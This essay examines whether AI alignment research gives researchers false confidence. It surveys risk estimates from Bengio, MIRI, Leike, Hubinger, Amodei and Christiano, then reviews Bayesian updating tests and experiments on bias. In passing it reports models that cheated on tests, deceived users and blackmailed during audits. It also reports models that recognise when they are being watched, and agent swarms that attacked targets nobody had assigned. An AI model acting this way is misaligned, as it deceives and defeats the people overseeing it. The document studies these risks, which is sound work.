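Bengio's growing optimism, which he credits to his own Scientist AI programme, is the best public case for the charge that moonshot research breeds false confidence. *AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), a January interview for Fortune, reports that three years earlier Bengio had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. By January he was very confident that people could build AI systems without hidden goals. His optimism had risen by a "big margin", but he gave no probability for either date. His risk estimate could have fallen from 50% to 20% or from 10% to 5%, so nobody can calculate his confidence gap or tell whether it grew.

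When Wiblin asked Bengio in April what had made him more optimistic, Bengio credited about eight months of mathematical work. It had turned his intuitions into precise conditions under which an AI would be extremely unlikely to do harm of its own accord. He was still far from a working system. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions. His optimism may well be justified, but he had not yet published the mathematics, so almost no one else could check it.

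His conduct does not fit the charge. He opposed the race to automate AI research and called for a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others. His work also addresses current systems, since the first planned use of his design is as a guardrail that estimates whether an existing AI agent's action would cause harm.

Some of Bengio's worry also shifted to a different risk. He told Wiblin that he now thinks a small group using AI to seize lasting power is more likely than people losing control of AI, partly because he sees a way to prevent the loss of control. A survey about only loss of control would therefore understate how worried he is.

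Bengio is unlikely to become complacent, however. He regards even a 1% chance of disaster as unacceptable, so he has the same reason to oppose the race at 40% as at 4%. His account of his own past is more useful to the critics of moonshots. He had known the arguments about losing control for more than a decade before ChatGPT but had paid them little attention. He says he believed the danger was far off and wanted to feel good about his work, which at the time was making AI smarter. This doesn't quite support the critics, because he was comforted by how distant the danger seemed and had no solution in mind.

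### MIRI's loss of hope

MIRI's theorists moved in the opposite direction. They concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that this programme had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

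*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction that first appeared on MIRI's website, still calls human extinction the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Yudkowsky and Soares published a popular book with the same message, and a year later they and Sabien were giving away a thousand copies (*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, 2026).

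This looks like strong evidence against the charge, but MIRI also admits in the strategy update that until recently it had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, despite how little technical progress anyone had made. This supports the critics of moonshots, who describe the same neglect.

MIRI said it turned to policy because its hope in technical solutions had fallen and because the public and policymakers had proved more receptive than it expected. The dates suggest that the second reason mattered a great deal. The research programme had failed by the end of 2020, and Yudkowsky described the situation as "incredibly grim" in late 2021, but MIRI made policy its priority only in 2023, after ChatGPT. If the earlier hope did harm, it did so by steering effort away from policy rather than by making MIRI's staff feel safe.

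Not every theorist followed MIRI. One commenter on the update thought that foundational research might still solve the technical problem within ten years, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach. A study that counted only MIRI's statements would miss such people, who may be the ones theory still reassures.

### A laboratory researcher reassured by results

Among prosaic researchers, Jan Leike of Anthropic is the clearest case of growing optimism. Early in 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo. Companies were training models much more heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and several of the resulting models cheated on tests or deceived their users. Leike later said that the memo "didn't age well", and in *Alignment is not solved*, published in January 2026, he wrote that he had never been more optimistic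 about alignment.

He credited automated auditing, in which one AI system puts the model being tested in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave, while another judges the result. By this measure, the Claude models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those released in May. Simple additions to the training data had also cut one group of harmful behaviours, which included blackmail, to almost nothing. Leike called the measure very imperfect but the best available.

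Such results should reassure people only to the extent that a misaligned model would have been likely to fail the test. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned and knows that an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass 30% of the time, a pass should lower the estimate to 7%. If a misaligned model can tell that it is being tested and passes 90% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 18%. An observer who lowers the estimate to 7% in the second case has gained 11 points of false confidence, even though the test report was accurate.

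Leike thought that awareness of being tested played a fairly small part. When Anthropic removed training data that made one model more aware of tests, the model became less aware of them and also less misaligned. An OpenAI researcher takes the opposite view in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* and has become extremely concerned that models are now so good at recognising when people are watching that future experiments will reveal almost nothing about how they would behave unobserved. If so, models will seem increasingly aligned whether or not they are, and clean results from prosaic research should reassure people less each year.

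The title of Leike's essay is a warning, and he described aligning superhuman systems as an unsolved problem on which his team had made little progress in some areas. But his optimism supports a plan that could be dangerous, especially if he is overconfident about the audits. He wants to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and then have it work out how to align superintelligence. Bengio considers using untrusted AI to design its successors the most dangerous bet the companies are making. A commenter on Leike's essay objected that many copies of one model, or of closely related models, would make the same subtle mistakes, with no independent researchers to catch them.

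Others find the same progress less reassuring. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a March post on the blog Windows on Theory, says models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Someone who holds this view can accept all of Leike's results and still raise their risk estimate.

### Warnings from people who do prosaic work

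Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, kept the good news separate from the rest. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he published in November 2025, he called most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. He returned to a presentation from early 2024 in which he had given three ways that training might produce a misaligned model, with a probability that each would be catastrophic:

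- Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, might be enough to make it misaligned. He had put this at 5–10% and now lowered it to 1–5%.
- Later training might accidentally select a misaligned persona, one of the characters the model can imitate. He had put this at 10–15%.
- Training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might reward a model for gathering power and resources. He had put this at 20–25%, and still found it the most worrying of the three.

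Hubinger gave no new figures for the later two dangers. If those estimates stayed at their midpoints and the three dangers are independent, his combined estimate fell only from about 37% to 34%. He argued that researchers had so far met only the easy versions of these problems, because people can still read what models do and notice when something is wrong. He explicitly refused to assume that success with current models will carry over to later ones.

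In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes Hubinger's reply. He agreed with Coxon, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. This figure does not represent a fall from 34%, because a catastrophic failure of alignment need not kill everyone or happen within ten years. Hubinger did not claim to have changed his mind, and he did not resign. His reply is evidence that years of prosaic research, with results he considered good, had left him about as worried as the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed, or more so.

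Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a longer public record. Alexander found that Amodei had discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before Amodei worked in the technology industry. In 2017, as a safety researcher at OpenAI, he hoped that organisations building AI could learn to cooperate, because he feared an arms race in which safety would suffer. Early in 2026, Transformer reported that he had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. None of this suggests that human feedback or clean test results had reassured him.

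*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable, for two reasons. Since roughly that summer, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mostly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His concern was that the same degree of misalignment had become more dangerous, and he didn't claim that alignment had become worse.

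Amodei also wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of the time. He thinks slowing down makes sense now because current models are so informative that another year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. By September 2026, his faith in prosaic research had therefore changed from a reason not to wait into a reason to wait. Critics can fairly complain that, by this reasoning, a pause is justified only once models are powerful enough to be dangerous, but the reasoning is consistent.

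Anthropic's conduct then changed to some extent. Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of employees, and it later delayed its next training run, but it kept building frontier models. Coxon attributes this to competition, saying that Anthropic understands the stakes but fears that others would be less careful. He thought many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes. If he is right, better evidence about the danger might change minds at OpenAI but would have little effect at Anthropic.

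Paul Christiano's statements fit poorly with the view that prosaic research comforts the people who do it. He gave prosaic alignment its name, and *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) credits him with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), published on 9 September, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He based these estimates on the recent growth in capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. He acted on this view by joining the board's safety committee, although he did not think the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable.

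In November Christiano told Patel that no current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wanted the companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. One reason he gave for his greater concern was the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, which again was news about AI capabilities and had little to do with alignment research.

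### Two tests of rational updating

None of these cases shows what the speakers should have believed. Two tests partly avoid this problem by measuring how a person's estimates change over time.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people expected to become more worried once they had seen more powerful AI, but had not yet raised their level of worry to match. A rational person can't stay in that position for long, because today's estimate should equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and sees a 40% chance of moving to 25% must expect to move to zero in the other 60% of cases, because 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 0% = 10%. If they expect anything above zero in those cases, their estimate should already be above 10%.

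The rule also limits the chance a person should give to a large change in their own estimate. Someone at 10% should see at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%. Dalrymple's estimate fell from about 45% to 6.5%, using the midpoints of his two ranges. The rule allows this, since someone at 45% can rationally see up to a 59% chance of such a fall. A return to 45% would be more surprising, because from 6.5% he should give it a chance of no more than 14%.

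Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, proposed the other test. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's estimate. They measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the estimate, so uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, so people should change their minds a lot only if, on average, they end up knowing more. Suppose an estimate moves from *a* to *b*. Carlsmith's rule requires the average of *b* to be *a*, so the average of (*b* − *a*)² is the average of *b*² minus *a*². The average fall in uncertainty, from *a*(1 − *a*) to *b*(1 − *b*), equals the same amount.

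Dalrymple's single change gives a movement of 0.148, which is less than the 0.187 reduction in his uncertainty. Someone who goes from 10% to 25% and back to 10% has a movement of 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 but no reduction, because their uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end. Someone who overreacts to each headline would probably show this pattern.

But rational people sometimes follow this path too. Suppose again that a person at 10% has a 40% chance of moving to 25% and a 60% chance of moving to zero. From 25%, they have an 80% chance of falling back to 10% and a 20% chance of rising to 85%. Each estimate is the average of those that may follow it, so the person is rational, but they will still go from 10% to 25% and back 32% of the time. Across all possible paths, movement and reduction both average 0.051. Leike's memo and his later optimism may fit this pattern, and he may have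 been right both times, since the models of early 2025 did deceive people and those of late 2025 did so less.

The test therefore applies only to groups. In this example, the difference between movement and reduction varies so much between paths that about 37 people would be needed to distinguish an average excess of 0.045 from chance at two standard errors. They would also have to reach their views independently. Those who gave their views in September 2026 plainly did not, since Hubinger was answering Coxon, and Christiano cited an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just called for extreme caution.

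Regularly asking enough people for their estimates could also show whether the excess movement clusters around test results or around the start and end of long-term projects. Public statements suggest a swing from hope to alarm, but they don't show whether the camps differ. Bengio, Leike and Dalrymple sounded hopeful in January 2026, and Amodei, Hubinger and Christiano sounded alarmed in September. Since these are different people, the swing might only reflect who was speaking.

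Both tests can also miss a steady error. Someone who estimates the risk at 2% every year when the evidence supports 20% has a confidence gap of 18 points throughout, but shows no drift, movement or reduction in uncertainty. A group can also fail a test without reasoning badly, because most people's estimates will rise together if AI advances faster than almost anyone had reason to expect.

### Why public statements mislead

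People have reasons to overstate or understate risk in public, and readers can't correct for this without knowing the direction of the bias. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, takes AI companies' warnings seriously but grants that it is reasonable to suspect them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking favourable rules. Alexander rejects such suspicions, pointing out that researchers outside the companies are just as worried and that people like Amodei gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Coxon thinks the bias runs the other way, with executives and senior researchers sounding calmer in the press than in private.

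Averaging, the physicist's remedy, doesn't help when one person gives different numbers to different audiences. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. They also quote him in April 2024 putting the existential threat above 50%. He may have been tactful with governments, or he may have had a longer period in mind the second time. Campaigners have motives as well. A participant in the discussion of MIRI's new strategy worried that an organisation that stakes its message on alignment being hard would lose credibility if the field appeared to make progress. Such an organisation would have a reason to dismiss even real progress.

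Small changes in the question can affect a risk estimate more than years of research do. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out estimates that Christiano gave in 2023. He put AI takeover at 22%, the death of most humans within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and an irreversibly ruined future within the same period at 46%. Only 11 points of the 20% came from takeover, and the rest from causes such as war. Alexander quotes him as once giving a "50/50 chance of doom" after human-level AI. The 15% of September 2026 covers only three years, so the drop from 50% does not show that Christiano became less worried. The 15% could also rise while his view of the eventual risk stayed the same, if he came to expect powerful AI sooner.

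Headlines can make estimates seem to change more than they did. In November, Christiano said the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin's headline gives his estimate as about 10%, which seems to be more than double the 4% he gave two months earlier. But in ratio terms, 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1%, so his estimate may hardly have changed. The one-year period had shifted by two months, but his September figures imply that this alone would raise 4% only to about 4.3%.

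The hardest defect to remove is that news about safety and capabilities arrives together. MIRI lost hope in technical solutions in the same years that GPT-4 impressed it, and Amodei cited both faster progress and a failure of alignment. It would help if people stated separately how likely superintelligence is within some period and how likely disaster is if it arrives. Christiano came close in November when he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance within a year. If takeover requires superintelligence and the total probability of takeover is 10%, the risk once superintelligence exists is about 30%. Had he thought superintelligence half as likely, the same view of alignment would have given a total of 5%. Alignment research can change the 30%, but most of the news he and Amodei cited was about the chance of superintelligence arriving.

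## Experiments on how people respond to reassuring findings

Researchers can use experiments to separate the effects of news about safety from those of news about capabilities. If they show a finding to a randomly chosen group and something else to the rest, any systematic difference between the groups' later answers comes from the finding. Economists and psychologists have run such experiments on school enrolment, cancer survival and the climate, and a related one on a simulated technology race. None of the experiments described here showed anyone a result from AI safety research, so their value depends on how closely each one resembles the situation of a company or ministry that has just received good news about a model.

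### Good news and weak evidence

Policymakers who read an alignment assessment, like officials who read an evaluation of an aid programme, have to decide how far to trust research they did not do. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how such people change their minds. Their results cover 378 policymakers, aid staff and researchers. At World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, 162 people completed the survey, and others took it by video call or in the banks' Washington offices.

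Respondents considered two hypothetical programmes, school meals and cash payments to families who send their children to school. They knew that enrolment was already 90%, and they assigned probabilities to the possible increases. An interviewer then showed them two study results, including one 2 percentage points above or below their own average forecast, and they assigned probabilities again. Respondents were randomly assigned good or bad news, and results with narrow margins of error, wide ones or none.

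Someone who expects a gain of 3 points, sees results that average 4 and moves to 3.5 gives the new evidence a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the evidence, and 1 means adopting it outright. A rational reader gives more weight to more precise evidence, but the same weight to good and bad news of equal precision. Respondents gave good news about 0.17 more weight than bad news. That estimate includes people whose weights fell somewhat outside the range from 0 to 1. Among those who stayed inside it, the difference was less than 0.08 and might have been due to chance. The evidence that people neglected precision is weaker still, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of three analyses.

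Vivalt and Coville then simulated a typical respondent who reads six studies, a normal number for a question in development economics. The respondent ended up expecting a gain of 4.5 points, almost 10% more than the 4.1 that a rational reader with the same starting beliefs would have expected. The range that the respondent thought 95% likely to contain the true effect was 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2, or 31% too narrow.

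A liking for good news explains only part of the inflated forecast. The median respondent treated results as if they were 0.23 points better than they were, which can raise an average by at most 0.23 points. The rest of the 0.4-point gap probably comes from giving the studies too much weight, because the studies averaged about 4.4 points and the rational reader's forecast was still below that. If the studies had been alarming, giving them too much weight would have made people too pessimistic.

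More evidence does not remove the bias toward good news. Someone who reads every result 0.23 points too high will also read the average of a thousand results too high by the same amount. If their starting belief counts for as much as three studies, their updated belief will contain a quarter of that error after one study and nine-tenths after 27. Vivalt and Coville therefore expect the bias to favour subjects that many people study, even when the results are mixed. Prosaic alignment researchers publish results constantly and theorists rarely do, so if the bias carries over to alignment, prosaic research would create more false confidence simply by producing more results. Theorists could still mislead people with promises, which this experiment did not include.

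Policymakers and researchers did not differ significantly in either bias, although policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain and knew less about the programmes. This is weak evidence that the groups are alike, because only about a fifth of the respondents were policymakers and the medians differed. The median policymaker read results as 0.52 points better than they were, compared with 0.18 points for the median researcher, a figure not distinguishable from zero.

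The results also affected how people allocated real money. In another part of the survey, 308 respondents divided funds among cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the team would carry out one person's choice. When the studies showed effects 1 point larger, the share respondents gave to cash transfers rose by 7.1 percentage points. Wide margins of error cut that share by 8.4 points and raised the share for further research by 5.7, so people did not ignore imprecision altogether. A company that responded to a weak safety test in the same way would do more testing before releasing the model.

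How a report expresses uncertainty also matters. In a follow-up with online workers, participants could bid up to 100 tokens for study results of varying precision. A rational bidder would have paid 39.8 tokens for the most precise result and 4.9 for the least. Participants who saw 95% confidence intervals offered 22.4 for the most precise result and 17.4 for the least. When they saw the equivalent sample sizes instead, they offered 25.9 and 14.6, which was closer to the rational bids but still far off. An alignment assessment could make its precision just as concrete by stating how many misaligned models out of a hundred the test would have caught.

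### When people favour good news

Other experimenters have found no general preference for good news. Thaler (2024), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, asked 1,521 people in the United States factual questions, such as what share of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. Participants gave a guess that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. A source that was either always right or always wrong then told them that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess, and they judged which kind of source it was. Since they considered both messages equally likely, neither should have affected their trust in the source.

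Participants rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, an estimate precise enough to rule out even a modest bias. The same method did detect bias in other cases. People trusted a message 5.3 points more if it suited their political party, and 8.5 points more if it told them they had done better on a quiz than they expected.

Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, used coloured balls instead of real-world facts. One urn held five blue balls and three red, the other held the reverse, and participants judged which urn the balls they saw came from. For some of them, one urn was worth a larger bonus, so each ball that suggested it was that urn was good news. They responded equally to good and bad news and on average came close to the rational answer, although individuals varied widely.

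Alignment researchers who assess their own company's model are most like Thaler's participants judging their own performance. A clean result is good news about both the model's safety and their own work. A regulator who reads the assessment is more like the officials at the development banks. Someone whose only stake is hoping that AI turns out well is like the people who read about leukaemia, and hope alone did not bias them. Theorists have as much reason as engineers to welcome news of their own success, so this evidence gives no reason to expect more bias in one camp than the other.

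Professional pride cannot fully explain the bias, because Vivalt and Coville also tested online workers with no career in aid, who favoured good news about as much as the professionals did. Thaler recruited from the same online marketplace and found no such bias, and the disagreement remains unexplained. Vivalt and Coville found no relationship between the strength of the bias and people's starting forecasts, which counts against one possible explanation. If people in the aid experiment had discounted the worst results because they reasonably doubted that a school programme could reduce enrolment, the bias should have been strongest among those whose forecasts started near zero.

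Even the largest of these biases may matter less than overlooking a test's weakness. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, then learns that it passed a test that misaligned models pass only 30% of the time. If the reader also thinks there is a 50% chance that the report is unreliable, in which case any model would have appeared to pass, the estimate should fall to 14%. If pride adds 8.5 points to the reader's trust in the report, the estimate falls to 12.9%, an error of about 1 point. But if misaligned models really pass the test 90% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 19%, so a reader who overlooks this weakness and settles on 14% is off by about 5 points.

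### Lower risk and riskier choices

These experiments mostly concern belief, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested what people do when they already know the danger. They paired online participants as rival companies. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

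Simple risk compensation predicts more Unsafe choices when the risk is lower. Fernández Domingos and Han committed in advance to comparing the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. In their main analysis of 338 players, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. A winner who behaved like the average player therefore faced a 51% chance of a setback in the 90% group and a 33% chance in the 60% group. For those chances to be equal, players in the 60% group would have had to choose Unsafe about 85% of the time.

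Players in the 10% group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time, which fits risk compensation. But the experimenters added this group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After controlling for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was not significant. Even if the whole difference was risk compensation, the effect was small. An average player who won faced a 6.4% chance of a setback, compared with 5.6% if they had chosen Unsafe as often as the 60% group.

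The rules of the game help explain why risk mattered so little. If both players always choose Safe in a nine-round race, they tie and each earns 59 units. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and can expect about 103 units if the maximum risk is 60%, or 99 if it is 90%. Choosing Unsafe once is profitable at every level of risk in the experiment.

A rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level in the race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This finding was exploratory, and it may partly reflect pairs that were reckless throughout. In a model that accounted for each pair's general level of caution, the odds ratio fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

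The experiment therefore weakens the idea that people automatically take more risk when conditions become safer. It does not test how they respond to a safety finding, because each group knew its maximum risk from the start and nobody learned partway through that the danger had fallen. Players could also see their current risk on the screen, which limited any confidence gap. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

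Drivers sometimes offset a safety improvement they can feel by driving less carefully. In the 1980s, a Munich taxi company ran part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering during an emergency stop. The psychologists Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed the fleet for about three years and found that the cabs with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the others. Observers who rode along as ordinary passengers noted that drivers with these brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less well.

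Prosaic alignment work is more like those brakes than theoretical work is, because a company notices at once when a model becomes easier to control. But taxi drivers have accidents often enough to learn roughly how much extra risk the brakes allow, while a company might see no warning before a catastrophe. The company could take enough extra risk to cancel or even outweigh the safety improvement without noticing.

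### Solar geoengineering and cutting emissions

Critics make a similar charge against moonshots in climate research. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Critics fear that hearing about this speculative remedy will make people less willing to cut emissions.

In *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) looked for this effect in 2,284 Americans. Everyone read three short texts on different topics, which disguised the purpose of the study. One group read a text about climate change that described solar geoengineering. A second group's climate text described ordinary ways of cutting emissions, and a third group read about racism instead of climate change. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions about the texts and could give the money to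 charity. In the geoengineering group, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% in the emissions group and 14.8% in the racism group.

The groups were also about equally likely to click on a climate petition. Support for a carbon tax was 3.71 on a five-point scale among people who read the geoengineering text and about 3.8 in the other groups, but the difference could be due to chance. The sample was large enough to rule out a change of more than about 5 percentage points in the share of people who donated.

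The results of similar experiments mostly agree. *In search of weakened resolve* (Austin and Converse, 2021) reports eight experiments with 2,514 people, in which reading a news article about solar geoengineering did not significantly weaken commitment to cutting emissions. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement* (Merk and Wagner, 2024) reports a test of messages on about 340,000 Facebook users. Mentioning geoengineering mostly did not change how willing they were to support an environmental charity.

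In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,509 Americans and gave some of them a description of solar geoengineering that covered both risks and benefits. Average support for eight climate policies did not change significantly. But people who read the description became 0.14 standard deviations less confident that technology could solve climate change without large cuts in emissions. They also agreed more strongly that failing to cut emissions now might force humanity to use unproven and harmful technologies. Reading about a remedy that involves spraying acid into the sky apparently made the problem look more serious. A theory of safe AI sounds harmless, so it might not have that effect.

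The effect also depends on tone. Antoan and colleagues cite an experiment by Raimi and colleagues in which a very optimistic text, suggesting that little more would be needed, reduced support for cutting emissions, while a more moderate text did not. In Anthropocene Magazine's *Does discussing geoengineering derail climate action?* (2024), Wagner also accepts that exaggerated messages can make people complacent or have the opposite effect, but thinks sensible descriptions do neither. If the same is true of AI, a careful account of Bengio's mathematics should do little harm, while a headline announcing that he has found a fix might do more.

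How people respond to a remedy may depend on whether they know it works. Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), in *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, used a group game to vary the effectiveness and certainty of geoengineering. Geoengineering generally led players to cooperate more on cutting emissions, but they made significantly smaller cuts as the technology became more effective and more certain. Players who stood to gain most from it tended to reduce their efforts, while those it could hurt tended to increase theirs.

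A speculative remedy did not make people complacent, contrary to what critics of moonshots claim, but a proven one led them to relax other precautions, as critics of prosaic research would expect. The game shows that better safety technology can change people's behavior, but not that it makes them overconfident. If geoengineering prevents more of the damage, each cut in emissions prevents less, so a well-informed player may sensibly make fewer cuts.

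Most participants in these studies were also members of the public, with no money or career invested in geoengineering. Wagner told Anthropocene Magazine that public opinion matters much less than what vested interests want. The same is probably true of AI, where a few executives and funders make most of the important decisions.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo mention a climate disaster game, by Andrews and colleagues, in which some players acted as citizens and others as policymakers. The citizens did not become complacent when geoengineering was available, but the policymakers to some extent expected them to. This suggests another explanation for the disagreement between the two camps, which is that alignment researchers may also overestimate how easily the other camp's work reassures people.

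### A direct test

A better experiment would test how alignment findings affect the beliefs and choices of laboratory staff and policymakers. Participants would first estimate the risk that a particular model will do serious harm within a year of release, and the risk that a superintelligence built with today's methods will cause a catastrophe. They would then be randomly assigned to read a prosaic result, a theoretical result or a neutral text. Afterwards they would estimate both risks again and choose whether to release a hypothetical model. They would also divide a research budget between current and future systems, which would show whether they were neglecting current ones.

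The neutral text should discuss AI risk without reporting any findings, since merely thinking about a danger can change someone's estimate of it. The experimenters could check for this effect by giving a fourth group a text on an unrelated subject, as Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo did.

To recognise false confidence, the experimenters need to know how informative each text is. For the prosaic result, they could tell participants that 20 in 100 models of this kind are misaligned and that this one has passed a test that every aligned model passes. Misaligned models would pass a stronger version of the test 30% of the time and a weaker one 90% of the time, so the warranted risk estimate is again 7% after the stronger version and 18% after the weaker one.

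The company in the release decision could face the same stakes as the developer in the dangerous valley. It would gain 10 units from releasing the model and lose 60 if the model proved misaligned, so it would break even at a 16.7% risk of misalignment. Participants who want to maximise the company's expected gain should therefore release the model after the stronger test and hold it back after the weaker one. Someone who releases it after the weaker test because they put the risk at 7% has too much confidence and has acted on it. Someone who correctly puts the risk at 18% and releases it anyway has some other motive.

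The theoretical text could describe a proof that applies only to a kind of AI nobody has built. Such a proof gives participants no reason to think the hypothetical model is safer, so any fall in their estimate of its risk, compared with the neutral group, would be false confidence. Another version could announce a new institute with no results yet, since critics of moonshots worry mostly about promises. It would be harder to say how far either text should change estimates about superintelligence.

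The number of participants needed depends on how much their answers vary. Suppose stated risks have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the experimenters want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups at the 5% significance level. They need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20²/5², or about 251 people per group. If first and later answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for each person's first answer leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the variance, so about 91 people per group are enough.

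A few large companies and ministries could supply the 273 people needed for three groups of 91. Detecting a 5-point difference between how laboratory staff and policymakers respond would take more people, about 181 in each of six groups, or almost 1,100 in all. Releasing the model is a yes-or-no decision, and detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who release it would take about 385 people per group.

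Even a large experiment of this kind would measure only how people respond to a text they read in a few minutes. Researchers who spend years on a project among colleagues who believe in it may become confident in ways that no short text can reproduce. Participants judging a hypothetical release also have no bonus at stake and no competitor about to launch a model, and the chief executives whose beliefs matter most are unlikely to take part.

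The experimenters could calculate how much risk participants should have perceived only because they had invented the test's error rate. Participants who used that rate perfectly might still badly misjudge the risk from a real model, because nobody knows how often a misaligned superintelligence would pass the tests that companies use today.

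## Decisions to train, release or hold back models

Chief executives may not take part in experiments, but they regularly decide whether to train and release real models, and their companies often explain why. These decisions are direct evidence of how executives act. One decision proves little, but a complete record covering a year or two could show whether test results affect what executives decide.

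### How to turn decisions into evidence

A researcher would list every decision in the period to start training, release, restrict or delay a model. Each entry would give the date, the safety findings from the previous 30 days and the findings the company cited. The two sets of findings need separate columns because a company can act on a finding without mentioning it, or justify a decision with a finding that came later. Rival launches, share sales and government demands need columns too. The person who classifies findings as good or bad should not know what the company did next, since they might be tempted to call a finding good because a release followed.

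Changes to a company's own rules also count as decisions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity acknowledged that version 3.0 of the company's safety policy moves away from hard commitments, though Anthropic could always revise them. A critic complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company will now release a model whenever its own arguments persuade it that the benefits exceed the risks. If so, false confidence has become more dangerous at Anthropic, because release decisions now depend more on how accurately its leaders estimate the risks. A fixed threshold can stop a release even when leaders believe it is safe.

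A list of only a company's pauses or only its releases is misleading. Suppose a company receives 25 good findings and 25 bad ones. It releases a model after every good finding and 20 of the bad ones, and pauses after the other five. Someone who lists only the pauses will see that each followed a bad finding and conclude that the company stops when it should. But a company that received only five bad findings and paused after all of them would have the same list. Someone who lists only the releases will see 25 after good findings and 20 after bad ones, but a company that never paused could have the same list. Only the full record shows that this company released a model after 100% of good findings and 80% of bad ones.

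Complete records of these decisions are hard to get because a company that sees a worrying result and carries on doesn't announce it. Even pauses can stay private for a while. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic revealed around the start of September that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Researchers could partly solve this problem by recording the status of every known model on the first of each month, so that carrying on is also recorded as a decision.

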